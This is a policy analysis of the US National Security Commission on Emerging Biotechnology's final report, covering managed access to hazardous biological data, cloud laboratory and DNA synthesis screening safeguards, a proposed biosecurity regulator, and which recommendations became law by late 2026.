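3. A researcher elsewhere searches the Web for related enzymes and finds measurements from three other laboratories. The controls and units allow her to put all four datasets on the same scale.
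4. She trains a model to predict an enzyme's performance from its sequence. She keeps some of the measurements out of training and uses them to check the predictions.
5. The model proposes new variants. A cloud laboratory makes and measures the best ones, and she adds the results to the Web.

Part of this is already under way. The National Science Foundation's *WOBD* project, which cites the commission's recommendation, links life-science datasets across institutions and offers templates for searching them.

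The same five steps would work if the first laboratory had measured how mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. Such data could help someone design a vaccine or a dangerous variant. None of the six criteria for AI-ready data covers this danger.

### What counts as sensitive

The commissioners define sensitive biological data as data that could "personally identify an individual or group of individuals," such as human genomes and biometric data. The definition suits the purpose of recommendation 4.2a, where it appears, which is to stop China from obtaining Americans' data in bulk. It would not cover a dataset on how a virus spreads between ferrets, even if the data were dangerous.

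The plan for the Web is slightly broader. It calls for safeguards in proportion to a dataset's sensitivity and leaves most decisions to be made case by case. The commissioners note that non-human data may be sensitive too, but their examples are manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which companies may want to keep secret. They also ask for "special consideration" of functional data, which describe what a biological system does. They give as their reason that these data provide key insights into biology, and they do not mention misuse.

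The commissioners never discuss in the chapter whether data about pathogens could give a model dangerous abilities, and they don't propose restricting data for that reason. They include viruses in their account of biological data, so the Web of Biological Data could contain viral data. In their section on biosafety and biosecurity, they write that controlling access to pathogens is no longer enough now that AI can help design proteins. They also want a new government entity to help with cybersecurity policies for biological data. The 2026 bill to create the Web also presents its safeguards mainly as cybersecurity, according to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026).

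This is a serious omission, because four biosecurity organizations had asked the commission for controls on access to such data a year before the final report. The commissioners' own reasoning also supports such controls. They warn that new technology can make harmless data sensitive, citing data on gut microbes, which scientists later found could identify individuals. Viral data can also become sensitive as AI models improve.

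The grand challenge makes the problem more pressing. The first item on the commissioners' list is working out how genes determine traits. The National Academies found that AI tools could not reliably make a virus more dangerous, partly because viral traits are complex. Research on crops and industrial microbes might not help much with viruses, but a general solution probably would.

### Five levels of access

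Others have since proposed ways to control hazardous data while leaving the rest open. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers called for safeguards after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, sees growing support for managed access, which NTI had already championed.

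*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version, sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
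| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Only for people with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

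For the top two levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment", where they would bring their software to the data and take away only results that had passed a safety check. Health researchers in England already use a similar system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Training a large model this way would need far more computing power than most such systems have.

Two experiments suggest that the choice of training data affects what a biological model can do. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But some of the researchers behind the five levels later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving out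 hazardous data therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download the data and add them back. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped design the levels, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet."

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them. A committee would review each decision by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would apply only to newly created data, from private companies as well as federal grantees.

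The commission's plan could accommodate all of this. NIST could add a hazard level to the metadata for AI-ready data, and the Web already needs access controls for medical records. The national laboratory that manages the Web might also have the computing power for a trusted research environment. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, proposed a similar combination in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), supporting "big moonshot projects and biodata factories" along with tiers of access for the data most open to misuse.

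### The case for keeping data open

Open data let scientists check one another's work and combine results without asking permission. Restrictions have slowed research before. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary. They therefore propose deadlines and appeals.

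Deciding what to restrict is also difficult. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance the data points that enable a dangerous prediction but not a related beneficial one. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, although the best models usually train on everything available. Graded access partly addresses this problem, because approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data, but it does not make the boundaries easier to draw. Level 1 alone would cover new sequences from every virus that infects an animal or plant.

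The evidence also does not fully match the proposal. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 concern viral sequences and proteins. Much of this data is already public, so rules for new data would not cover it. The strictest levels mostly cover functional data, such as measurements of how mutations affect transmission. Bloomfield and colleagues assume such data is especially useful for dangerous designs, but acknowledge that several models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revision.

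Timing could be the worst problem in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who supports the levels, notes that scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on January 10, 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus attached to human cells might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 was. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus, which officials could later withdraw, would reduce the delay but leave some hazardous data open.

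An alternative is to leave data open and watch for new datasets on virulence or transmissibility, as a warning that models may soon gain dangerous abilities. This would burden researchers less, but others could copy a published dataset before anyone watching noticed it. Restrictions therefore make most sense for a small amount of new functional data on human viruses, which few laboratories can produce and nobody can recall after publication. The argument for broad controls on viral sequences is weaker, since so many are already public.

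### Who may use a cloud laboratory

The recommendation on cloud laboratories includes no checks on customers, samples or experiments, although the four biosecurity organizations had asked for all three. The National Science Foundation could add them during its planning phase, but the commissioners do not ask it to. They present the network as a way to generate data and do not address the organizations' worry that some of those data could be hazardous.

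The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) warns that cloud laboratories could become targets for illicit procurement, foreign acquisition and technology theft, and that the laboratories' awareness of these risks varies greatly. It recommends that they combine export control compliance with biosafety, biosecurity and research security measures. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not rank cloud laboratories among today's main biological risks, but says there is a real danger that someone could use them to generate data for improving a pathogen. It recommends starting now on safeguards modeled on gene synthesis screening, with common standards and laws to enforce them.

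Checking requests may be harder than checking customers. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filtering requests by content works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. The paper is about AI design tools, and it proposes three tiers of customer checks for them, based on rules against money laundering. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also recommends verifying users, with stricter access for riskier tools. The same reasoning applies to cloud laboratories, where an order for an unfamiliar protein may match nothing on a list of known hazards.

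Customer checks can confirm that someone works at a real university but reveal little about what that person intends, so operators would still need to keep records and review unusual experiments. The National Science Foundation could easily introduce these measures in the laboratories that the commission wants to fund by making them a condition of each grant. Applying them to commercial laboratories that take no federal money would require a separate law.

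## The plan for biosecurity and the limits set on biodefense

Only one of the final report's 49 recommendations, 4.4a, is devoted to biosafety and biosecurity, but the commissioners count it among their top priorities. They want a single federal entity to write and enforce the rules on dangerous biology, including rules for screening DNA orders. Four biosecurity organizations had requested such screening a year earlier. The commissioners do not ask anyone to test general AI models for biological risk, and they leave most of biodefense to others.

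### What the commissioners left to others

NSCEB defines national security broadly enough to include health and food, but makes recommendations only about biotechnology. The commissioners say that some biological threats don't involve biotechnology, but that they did not want to duplicate existing work. They refer readers to the Defense Department's Biodefense Posture Review and to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a nongovernmental panel that is now part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, for the wider subject. The panel's 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* covers natural disease, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, with 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

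*Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a working group that the think tank launched in fall 2025 to find quick fixes for gaps in American biodefense. Twenty-five years after the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still judged the country unprepared for a biological attack. The commission also named AI as the next major technology priority for biodefense.

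This division of labor makes sense for hospital capacity or a natural flu pandemic, but it does not explain why the commissioners wrote so little about engineered pandemics, which depend on emerging biotechnology and so fall within their scope. It also had a drawback, because a commission that Congress created, with four legislators as members, had a better chance of changing the law than a think tank's panel.

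The commissioners' plan does include some biodefense. They expect the Web of Biological Data, new pilot factories and the grand research challenges to help scientists produce medicines against biological threats. They also want the Defense Department to deploy a "pathogen-agnostic" detection system. Unlike an ordinary test, which looks for a particular microbe, such a system could detect one nobody had seen before.

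An engineered virus would require this kind of detection, but the commissioners do not ask Congress to create or fund it in any of the 49 recommendations, as listed. They mention it while introducing four recommendations on other subjects: investment in China, export controls, wargames and intelligence. Their example for the wargames is soldiers with biological enhancements. In the intelligence recommendation, they ask intelligence agencies to tell Congress what resources the agencies need to analyze threats from biotechnology, which might improve warning of an attack but would not detect one.

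### Mastery as a deterrent

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and led negotiations for the treaty that bans them. NSCEB reports that, in the State Department's assessment, Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programs despite the treaty. The commission rules out an American offensive program and argues that the best deterrent is to "master biotechnology", so that the country can prevent, detect and respond to any biological event.

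Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which persuades an attacker that the attack will fail. The commissioners argue for denial, though they do not use these terms. Unlike retaliation, denial does not require a government to identify the attacker, which would be useful against the untraceable pathogens that the commissioners imagine elsewhere in their report.

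Denial should work best against a government that wants a military result. Its planners have other weapons and would have little reason to release a virus among troops who could get a vaccine within days. But this works only if the planners know about the defenses and the defenses are fast. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A government that wanted only a few weeks of disruption, and expected to stay anonymous, could ignore a defense that slow.

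A terrorist group or a lone attacker is harder to deter. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may consider an attack successful if it kills thousands before a vaccine arrives. They may also expect to die, or know nothing about American detection systems. Better defenses would still save lives, but by limiting the damage after deterrence had failed.

CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, supports this more cautious view. It recommends tailoring deterrence to particular actors and types of attack instead of relying on the usual means. It notes a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological agents covertly, and concludes that governments cannot eliminate some of these risks and will have to manage them.

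Progress in biotechnology may also increase the number of possible attackers. The commissioners write that machines for making DNA cost only tens of thousands of dollars, and that falling costs will let more people do more with biology. If some of those people cannot be deterred, the government has to make dangerous materials and services harder for them to obtain. Mastering the technology does not by itself restrict access, which depends largely on the rules.

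### Why the commissioners think the current rules fail

*Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, section 4.4 of the NSCEB's final report, criticizes two of the government's main tools. One is the moratorium, which it calls a stop-work order on innovation. Scientists and officials resort to moratoriums when research gets ahead of the existing rules. The section's example is the early days of genetic engineering, when researchers called for a pause on their own work and then spent years developing oversight with the government.

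The pause in the 1970s is a weak example of the harm a pause can do. The commissioners date American leadership in biotechnology from that same decade, so the field evidently survived, and the resulting oversight may have helped by reassuring the public.

The other tool is the list of hazards. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Lists work well for known dangers but badly for new ones, such as an AI-designed protein that acts like a listed toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. The commissioners add that the government does not routinely evaluate either tool, so it does not know how much safety it gains or how much innovation it loses. The complaint is fair, but it also undercuts their claim that the country has spent 20 years "trying and failing" to prevent harm without stifling innovation.

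Responsibility is also scattered. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories on different schedules and ask the same questions. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FBI and the White House all have a part in gene synthesis policy, and as of February 2025 the standards were voluntary. Many of the agencies consider biosecurity peripheral to their main work. A chart in the report lists jobs that no agency does, including running a system for reporting problems without blame.

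The White House's entry in that chart includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, almost three months before the report appeared. The error is small, but the revocation shows how easily a policy that rests on an executive order can be undone.

Finally, the commissioners criticize the government for moving too slowly. It took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening, first issued in 2010, and in that time scientists developed CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold. It took 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Experts have called for a fundamental reassessment of the Select Agent Program since at least 2015, but the government has not made the necessary changes.

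### The lesson they drew from ChatGPT

The commissioners use AI as their example of a government caught unprepared. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, which many industry leaders signed. The government created the AI Safety Institute within NIST about a year after ChatGPT's release. The commissioners write that this "reactive approach lowered confidence" in the government's ability to oversee transformational technology. They want rules for biotechnology in place before a similar event in that field.

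The delay is good evidence for their point about preparation. The leading companies kept training larger models after the letter, so it cannot show what harm a pause would do and is poor evidence for their point about moratoria. The episode does show that people who see a danger and no credible regulator may ask for the most drastic measure available.

The commissioners also judge the institute only by how long it took to set up. They do not discuss its work or suggest a role for it in testing AI models for biological risk. Less than a year earlier, their staff had been more positive, naming the institute's consortium of companies and researchers as a possible model for overseeing gene synthesis.

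### One entity with five jobs

Recommendation 4.4a is very general. The commissioners ask Congress to make the executive branch promote "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology work. They offer a new entity as "one solution", so Congress could follow the recommendation's wording without creating one. They reject letting each agency manage its own measures, as the government had planned in December 2024, because that would leave the gaps and duplication in place.

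The entity would have five responsibilities:

1. **Find risks.** It would look continually for weaknesses in biotechnology and its oversight, partly by testing equipment and "advanced tools" in a laboratory. It would run a no-fault reporting system, a channel for whistleblowers and regular forums with industry and universities.
2. **Pay for better safeguards.** It would fund ambitious projects quickly, in the style of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. One project would use machine learning to rate how worrying a new sequence or organism is. Others would help biosafety officers judge experiments that fit no existing policy.
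3. **Spread good practice.** It would standardize safety practices across the agencies that fund research and help train specialists.
4. **Make and enforce rules.** It would immediately modernize the Select Agent Program and enforce gene synthesis screening. It would also license all high-containment laboratories, accredit their safety staff and, over time, take on other policies.
5. **Work with other countries.** It would improve shared standards and exchange information to prevent misuse.

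The fourth job, licensing high-containment laboratories, would bring the most change. These laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4, or BSL-3 and BSL-4) handle pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease and often spread through the air. A comprehensive license would cover private laboratories that take no federal money and so are not bound by the conditions on federal grants. It would also address accidents, which Congress had left out of the commission's instructions.

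The machine-learning project is the plan's most direct use of AI for safety. Most screening software compares an order with known dangerous sequences. A model that predicted what a protein does could flag a dangerous design that resembles none of them, but such predictions are still unreliable for new proteins. Developers might also need data on what makes proteins or viruses harmful, and those data could help an attacker. The entity would therefore need the kind of controlled access to hazardous data that the commissioners left out of their plan for the Web.

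NSCEB notes that China participates in 200 more technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does. A larger American presence would help the entity spread a screening standard abroad. It would need to do so because customers whom American companies refuse can order from foreign ones.

### From voluntary screening to enforcement

The commission's staff had worked out much of the screening plan in June 2024. In NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), they warned that voluntary guidance might not prevent harm, and proposed that Congress designate an entity to run a repeating cycle of four steps:

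- Set minimum standards for companies that make DNA, or the machines that make it, if they are based in the United States or ship there.
- Verify through joint exercises that companies meet the standards, since a company's own statement is not enough. Separate, voluntary stress tests would look for ways around even good screening.
- Collect reports of suspicious activity and fund research on better methods.
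- Revise the standards with advice from a forum of users, companies and other interested groups.

Companies currently decide for themselves when an order is worrying enough to report, and many set the threshold so high that they report very little. The staff's most useful idea was to have the government define several levels of concern. Reports at the lowest level would be easy to make, perhaps automatic, so that officials could see patterns across the industry.

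Suppose a start-up orders a gene for an enzyme designed by an AI tool. A company that screens only against known hazards finds no match and ships the DNA. If the staff's reporting system and the final report's machine-learning project both existed, software would also estimate what the enzyme does. It might give the enzyme a moderate rating because its predicted shape resembles a toxin's. The company would file a low-level report, and analysts might find that the same customer had ordered related pieces from two other sellers, which no single seller could have noticed. If the customer turned out to be designing a harmless treatment, the analysts could use the false alarm to improve the standard.

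The staff left open whether the government or a public-private partnership should coordinate all this. They offered several models, including the aviation system in which airlines share safety data. They also warned that an inflexible law could be ineffective or burdensome, or even create perverse incentives.

On the first question, the commissioners chose a government entity and made enforcement one of its immediate tasks. They kept the forums and the testing of weaknesses, but the recommendation does not specify which companies the rules would cover, how officials would verify compliance or what companies would have to report. Congress would have to decide these points, and senators returned to them in a 2026 biosecurity bill.

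### The Commerce Department as regulator

NSCEB calls the Department of Commerce the "logical place" for the entity because the department promotes innovation, has experience in measurement and standards through NIST, and focuses on security. There is a good case for this choice, since nobody can enforce screening without a technical standard, and NIST specializes in writing such standards. Commerce also administers export controls, so it has experience refusing companies permission to sell. And it has a smaller stake in pathogen research than the National Institutes of Health, which funds and oversees such work.

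The main objection is that Commerce exists largely to help American business. The commissioners' other recommendations would strengthen this role by asking the department to set priorities for a fund that invests in biotechnology start-ups, develop facilities where companies can scale up production, create a $120 million center for drug manufacturing, and promote American biotechnology abroad. Commerce could then have to regulate a company that its own fund had backed.

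Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics doubted that one agency could do both.

Expertise is another problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now run the Select Agent Program, and their inspectors know how to handle dangerous pathogens. Commerce would have to hire or borrow such people, because an official who can judge whether a foreign buyer should get a fermenter may not know whether a laboratory's air filters would keep a virus from escaping.

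The commissioners' endnotes cite three earlier proposals for a national agency or authority. Texas A&M University's Scowcroft Institute, one of the four organizations that had written to the commission, published one of them in January 2025 under a title calling for an "independent" body. A regulator outside any department would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would take longer to build and might have fewer allies in budget disputes.

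The Department of Commerce seems a sensible agency to set screening standards, but it is doubtful that it should license high-containment laboratories. Congress could reduce the conflict between trade and public safety by legally requiring the entity to put safety first and giving it a director whom the department's trade officials could not overrule, but the commissioners propose neither measure.

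### What became of the 2024 requests

The table compares the final report with what the four biosecurity organizations had requested in April 2024.

| Request | Final report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All DNA sellers screen, and all buyers use sellers that do | The entity enforces screening, but the commissioners do not define its scope or mention buyers | Adopted in part |
| Common norms and wider international cooperation | The entity works on standards and shares information abroad | Adopted |
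| A risk-assessment group for AI models, with clear duties | The entity assesses biotechnology and tests "advanced tools" | Softened |
| Federal review before risky research starts | The entity gradually takes over existing policies on such research | Softened |
| Competition as only one input to oversight | A new office compares the United States with its rivals, with no stated link to oversight | Softened |
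| Mandatory tests of risky AI models before release | No such requirement | Absent |
| Possible limits on access to the most dangerous design tools | No such limits | Absent |
| Controlled access to data that raise pandemic risk | Safeguards mainly for privacy and commercial secrets | Absent |
| Checks on cloud laboratory customers, samples and experiments | No such checks | Absent |

The organizations were most successful when they asked for control over physical DNA. The commission's staff had left screening out of their January 2024 options on AI, but by April 2025 the commissioners wanted the government to enforce it.

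For AI models, however, the commission's 49 recommendations include neither the independent risk-assessment group nor the publication guidance that the staff had suggested. In the report's six chapters, the commissioners never ask the government, developers or anyone else to evaluate general AI models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots, for biological risk.

Officials might interpret the entity's duties to cover it, at least in part. "Advanced tools" could include biological design tools, and the report's glossary defines biosecurity to include information and technology related to pathogens. But the entity would still have no clear authority to demand access to a company's chatbot before release, or to delay the release if the chatbot proved dangerous. The four organizations had raised the same problem about the staff's proposed group.

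The commissioners do not explain the omission. In 2023 they wrote that other government bodies were already studying the risks of AI. In the final report they note that lawmakers are "still grappling" with how to legislate on AI safety. They may have preferred to stay out of that dispute, particularly since they wanted a unanimous report.

Another reasonable argument for concentrating on DNA is that screening works whether a design came from an American chatbot, a Chinese model that anyone can download, or a human expert. It therefore covers models that no American test could keep off the internet. But it would not stop a model from helping someone grow or spread a pathogen they already had, or from explaining how to avoid placing a screened order. Testing models and screening DNA cover different steps of an attack, and the commissioners chose only DNA screening.

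### How two of the organizations responded

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one of the four organizations, endorsed the final report two days after it appeared. *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supports the report's recommendations as ways to improve coordination, remove barriers to commercialization, train workers and secure supply chains. Yong-Bee Lim, the federation's associate director of global risk, welcomed the chance to realize the promise of biotechnology "while reducing the risks of misuse." His colleague Nazish Jeffery wrote that advocates would need to keep refining the recommendations and adding new ones. The statement does not repeat the 2024 request for mandatory tests of AI models.

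NTI|bio, another of the four, was more specific about what was missing. Its *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* followed a discussion on Capitol Hill on September 10, 2025, whose speakers included Senator Young, Sam Weiss Evans of the commission and James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience. NTI|bio endorsed the single entity and the commission's general approach to governance, and warned that some DNA companies screen rigorously, others only partially and some not at all.

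NTI|bio asked Congress to reserve at least 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment for biosafety and biosecurity, which would protect that work from competition with more popular spending. At the commission's proposed level of spending, the share would be $30 million to $60 million a year. A fixed percentage would not guarantee results, but it would give the second of the entity's five jobs a dependable budget.

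NTI also asked Congress to require biosecurity reviews before agencies award grants, and to make federally funded researchers buy DNA only from companies that screen carefully. The purchasing rule is narrower than the 2024 request, which covered every buyer. NTI|bio still wanted Congress to set enforceable standards.

NTI|bio's last request would partly fill the gap on AI. It asked for at least $8 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to develop safety standards and guardrails for AI-enabled biology. At $8 million a year, this would cost $40 million over five years, half of what the commissioners want to spend on cloud laboratories.

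## What became law and what did not

By early December 2026, Congress had written much of the commission's advice on military biotechnology into law and had restricted Chinese suppliers. It had not created the national biotechnology office or the Web of Biological Data, and it had not passed the Senate bill closest to the commission's biosecurity recommendation. The main new safeguard came from the White House, which in November 2026 told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

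### How a recommendation becomes a bill

The commission cannot make law, but its four sitting legislators can introduce bills. On April 9, 2025, one day after the final report appeared, Senator Alex Padilla and the other three introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, the National Law Review reported. The commission also publishes bill text for other members of Congress to adopt. Its *Legislative Drafts* includes two drafts on scientific advice for Congress and one on training federal employees in biotechnology.

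The commission mainly uses the annual defense authorization act (NDAA) to get its proposals into law, which can take less than a year. The commission's staff listed a Defense Department "sandbox" for AI and biology as an option in January 2024, the commission sent Congress its legislative proposals in May, and the sandbox was law by the end of December.

NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments that House members submitted to the latest defense bill and matches each to the final report's recommendations. Two commissioners, Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, submitted six of them. The list matches none of the 13 to the biosecurity recommendation, 4.4a, though one would have the State Department work with allies on biotechnology and biosecurity.

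At the start of 2026, NSCEB counted 21 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations. By May 1, its count had risen to 26. It was still 26 on August 1, although the number of separate bills based on the recommendations had risen from 21 to 32 over those three months.

These counts are better evidence that Congress agreed with the commission than that the commission influenced Congress, because a provision can "reflect" a recommendation in part or match something Congress was already planning to do. The evidence of influence is stronger where the commission drafted the text, an outsider traced a provision to the final report, or a bill names the commission.

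### The defense acts for 2025 and 2026

The commission's influence is clearest in the act for fiscal year 2025. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) describes four provisions that came from its May 2024 proposals:

- The Defense Department must publish a biotechnology roadmap every year.
- It must start the AI and biology sandbox with industry.
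- The intelligence agencies must quickly assess China's biotechnology and its efforts to gain superiority.
- They must also write a strategy for identifying threats from biotechnology, especially weak points in supply chains.

This account comes from the commission itself, but it is credible because the commission worked on the text with Congress and had published similar ideas months earlier. The last three provisions resemble options in the staff's January 2024 paper on AI and biology. That paper also suggested an independent group to assess the biological risks of AI models, but the four provisions do not include one.

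The act for fiscal year 2026 went further. The House passed the final version by 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and President Trump signed it later that month. The act includes new funding authority for the Defense Department's work on biotechnology, a preference for bio-based products that meet military needs, and measures to make biological data more useful for AI. It also includes provisions on ethical development and on reporting on China's progress.

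Sources outside the commission have documented its influence on these defense provisions. The law firm Goodwin (2025) traces them to the commission's final report, and INSS's *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis from the National Defense University, connects them to the commission's warnings about China.

### The ban on Chinese suppliers

The same act contains the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies and recipients of federal grants and loans from using equipment or services from biotechnology "companies of concern". The commission had proposed a narrower ban, limited to companies that work with the national security agencies or the health department.

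Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025) explains that the ban takes effect in stages. After the government issues guidance, officials have up to a year to revise federal contracting rules. The ban applies to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) 60 days after that revision, and to newly designated companies 90 days after it. Existing contracts get a further five years, so a drug developer that already relies on a listed Chinese manufacturer could keep using it into the 2030s. Many respondents to the industry survey had said that switching manufacturers could take years.

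Congress also included an exception to protect patients. A manufacturer normally needs an agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs to take part in Medicaid's drug rebate program, but a company can stay in the program if the ban prevents it from signing or keeping that agreement.

The Pentagon updated the 1260H list in June 2026. The new version includes Chinese biotechnology companies with ties to the military, according to NSCEB.

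The commission probably helped the ban pass by endorsing it, but did not originate the idea. Lawmakers had introduced bills against Chinese suppliers in 2024, more than a year before the final report, and the drug industry was already debating them. The commission can more plausibly claim credit for a smaller measure, the International Trade Commission's investigation of Chinese subsidies and pricing in biotechnology. The trade agency opened the investigation after the final report recommended one, and held a public hearing in May 2026.

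### The defense bill for 2027

Both Armed Services Committees added biotechnology provisions to their bills for fiscal year 2027 in June 2026. NSCEB highlighted four of them:

- prizes for military research on biotechnology;
- permission to spend the Industrial Base Fund on biotechnology and biomanufacturing;
- a review of whether military product specifications put biological materials at a disadvantage;
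- a briefing on the Pentagon's shelf-stable blood program.

None of the four concerns biosafety or biosecurity.

*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that the House passed its bill in July by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines. The margin was 4 votes, compared with 200 for the previous year's final act. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization act as a pending Senate bill, S. 4784. Congress nearly always finishes its defense act, so the provisions may still become law, but the commission will probably have little time left to defend them.

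### The national office and the Web of Biological Data

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387 and H.R. 2756) would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President to coordinate federal research, regulation, workforce policy and national security work on biotechnology. The commission clearly influenced the bill, since its own members introduced it. Bice submitted it as an amendment to the defense bill in the summer of 2026, 15 months after its introduction, but it was still not law at the end of November.

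Lawmakers introduced the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770) on June 11, 2026. It would direct the Department of Energy to build the Web, as the commission had recommended. Two commissioners, Young and Padilla, are among its four Senate sponsors. In March, lawmakers from both parties had introduced two other biological data bills, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and America's Living Library Act, the second of which would provide for collecting and sequencing organisms from public lands. House appropriators also encouraged the National Institutes of Health to study how to link AI-ready biomedical datasets. This is a much weaker step than creating the Web, but it does not need a new law.

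The proposal for cloud laboratories has moved fastest, because the National Science Foundation could act on it without a new law. In the summer of 2026 the Foundation announced a $400 million national network of laboratories that AI systems can program. The commission had asked for $80 million. The Foundation presented the network as part of the Genesis Mission, a program the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The commission's recommendation may have helped, but the administration also had its own reasons for wanting to automate research.

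### The commission's comparison with China

In June 2026, NSCEB compared what the two governments had done in five areas of its plan. Biosafety and biosecurity were not among them.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | A bill to create one, not yet passed | A priority for 20 years, renewed in the 2026 five-year plan |
| Regulation | Bills to speed up commercialization and improve risk assessment | Faster approval of drugs and clinical trials after reforms in the 2010s |
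| Infrastructure | $400 million for scale-up facilities, none of them operating | A 2023 list of 32 molecules that companies get incentives to make, and partnerships for pilot plants |
| Investment | A bill for a federal investment fund | About 1,800 government funds by 2021, with goals of more than $1.5 trillion |
| Data | Bills on standards and collection | A directive to build a national data system, partly to train AI |

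The contrast between American bills and Chinese programs supports the commission's complaint that Congress moves slowly, but the comparison is uneven. The figure for the Chinese funds is a fundraising target, and the funds may have raised or spent far less. A list of government actions also leaves out private investors, who provide much of American companies' money. The commission claims that China is following its playbook, but many of the Chinese measures came before the final report, so it is more accurate to say that the commissioners recommended things China was already doing.

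Commenting on the comparison, Young said that policymakers had moved forward on more than half of the recommendations, but that some of the boldest, such as simpler regulation and manufacturing infrastructure, were not yet in place (NSCEB, 2026).

### Biosecurity orders from the White House

President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research on May 5, 2025, less than a month after the final report. The order called for an end to federal funding for the riskiest gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. It also required officials to revise or replace the government's 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

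That framework applied only to researchers with federal money, so the order asked for a strategy to cover everyone else, with proposals for legislation, within 180 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed this and urged the White House to start working with Congress earlier, because wider rules would need clearer legal authority.

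The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 linked the same problem to AI, warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The plan called for enforceable screening at institutions with federal research funding and for a way for DNA companies to share data about suspicious customers. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with the security agencies on evaluating AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. The commissioners had not recommended any such tests, and the plan does not oblige companies to hand over their models.

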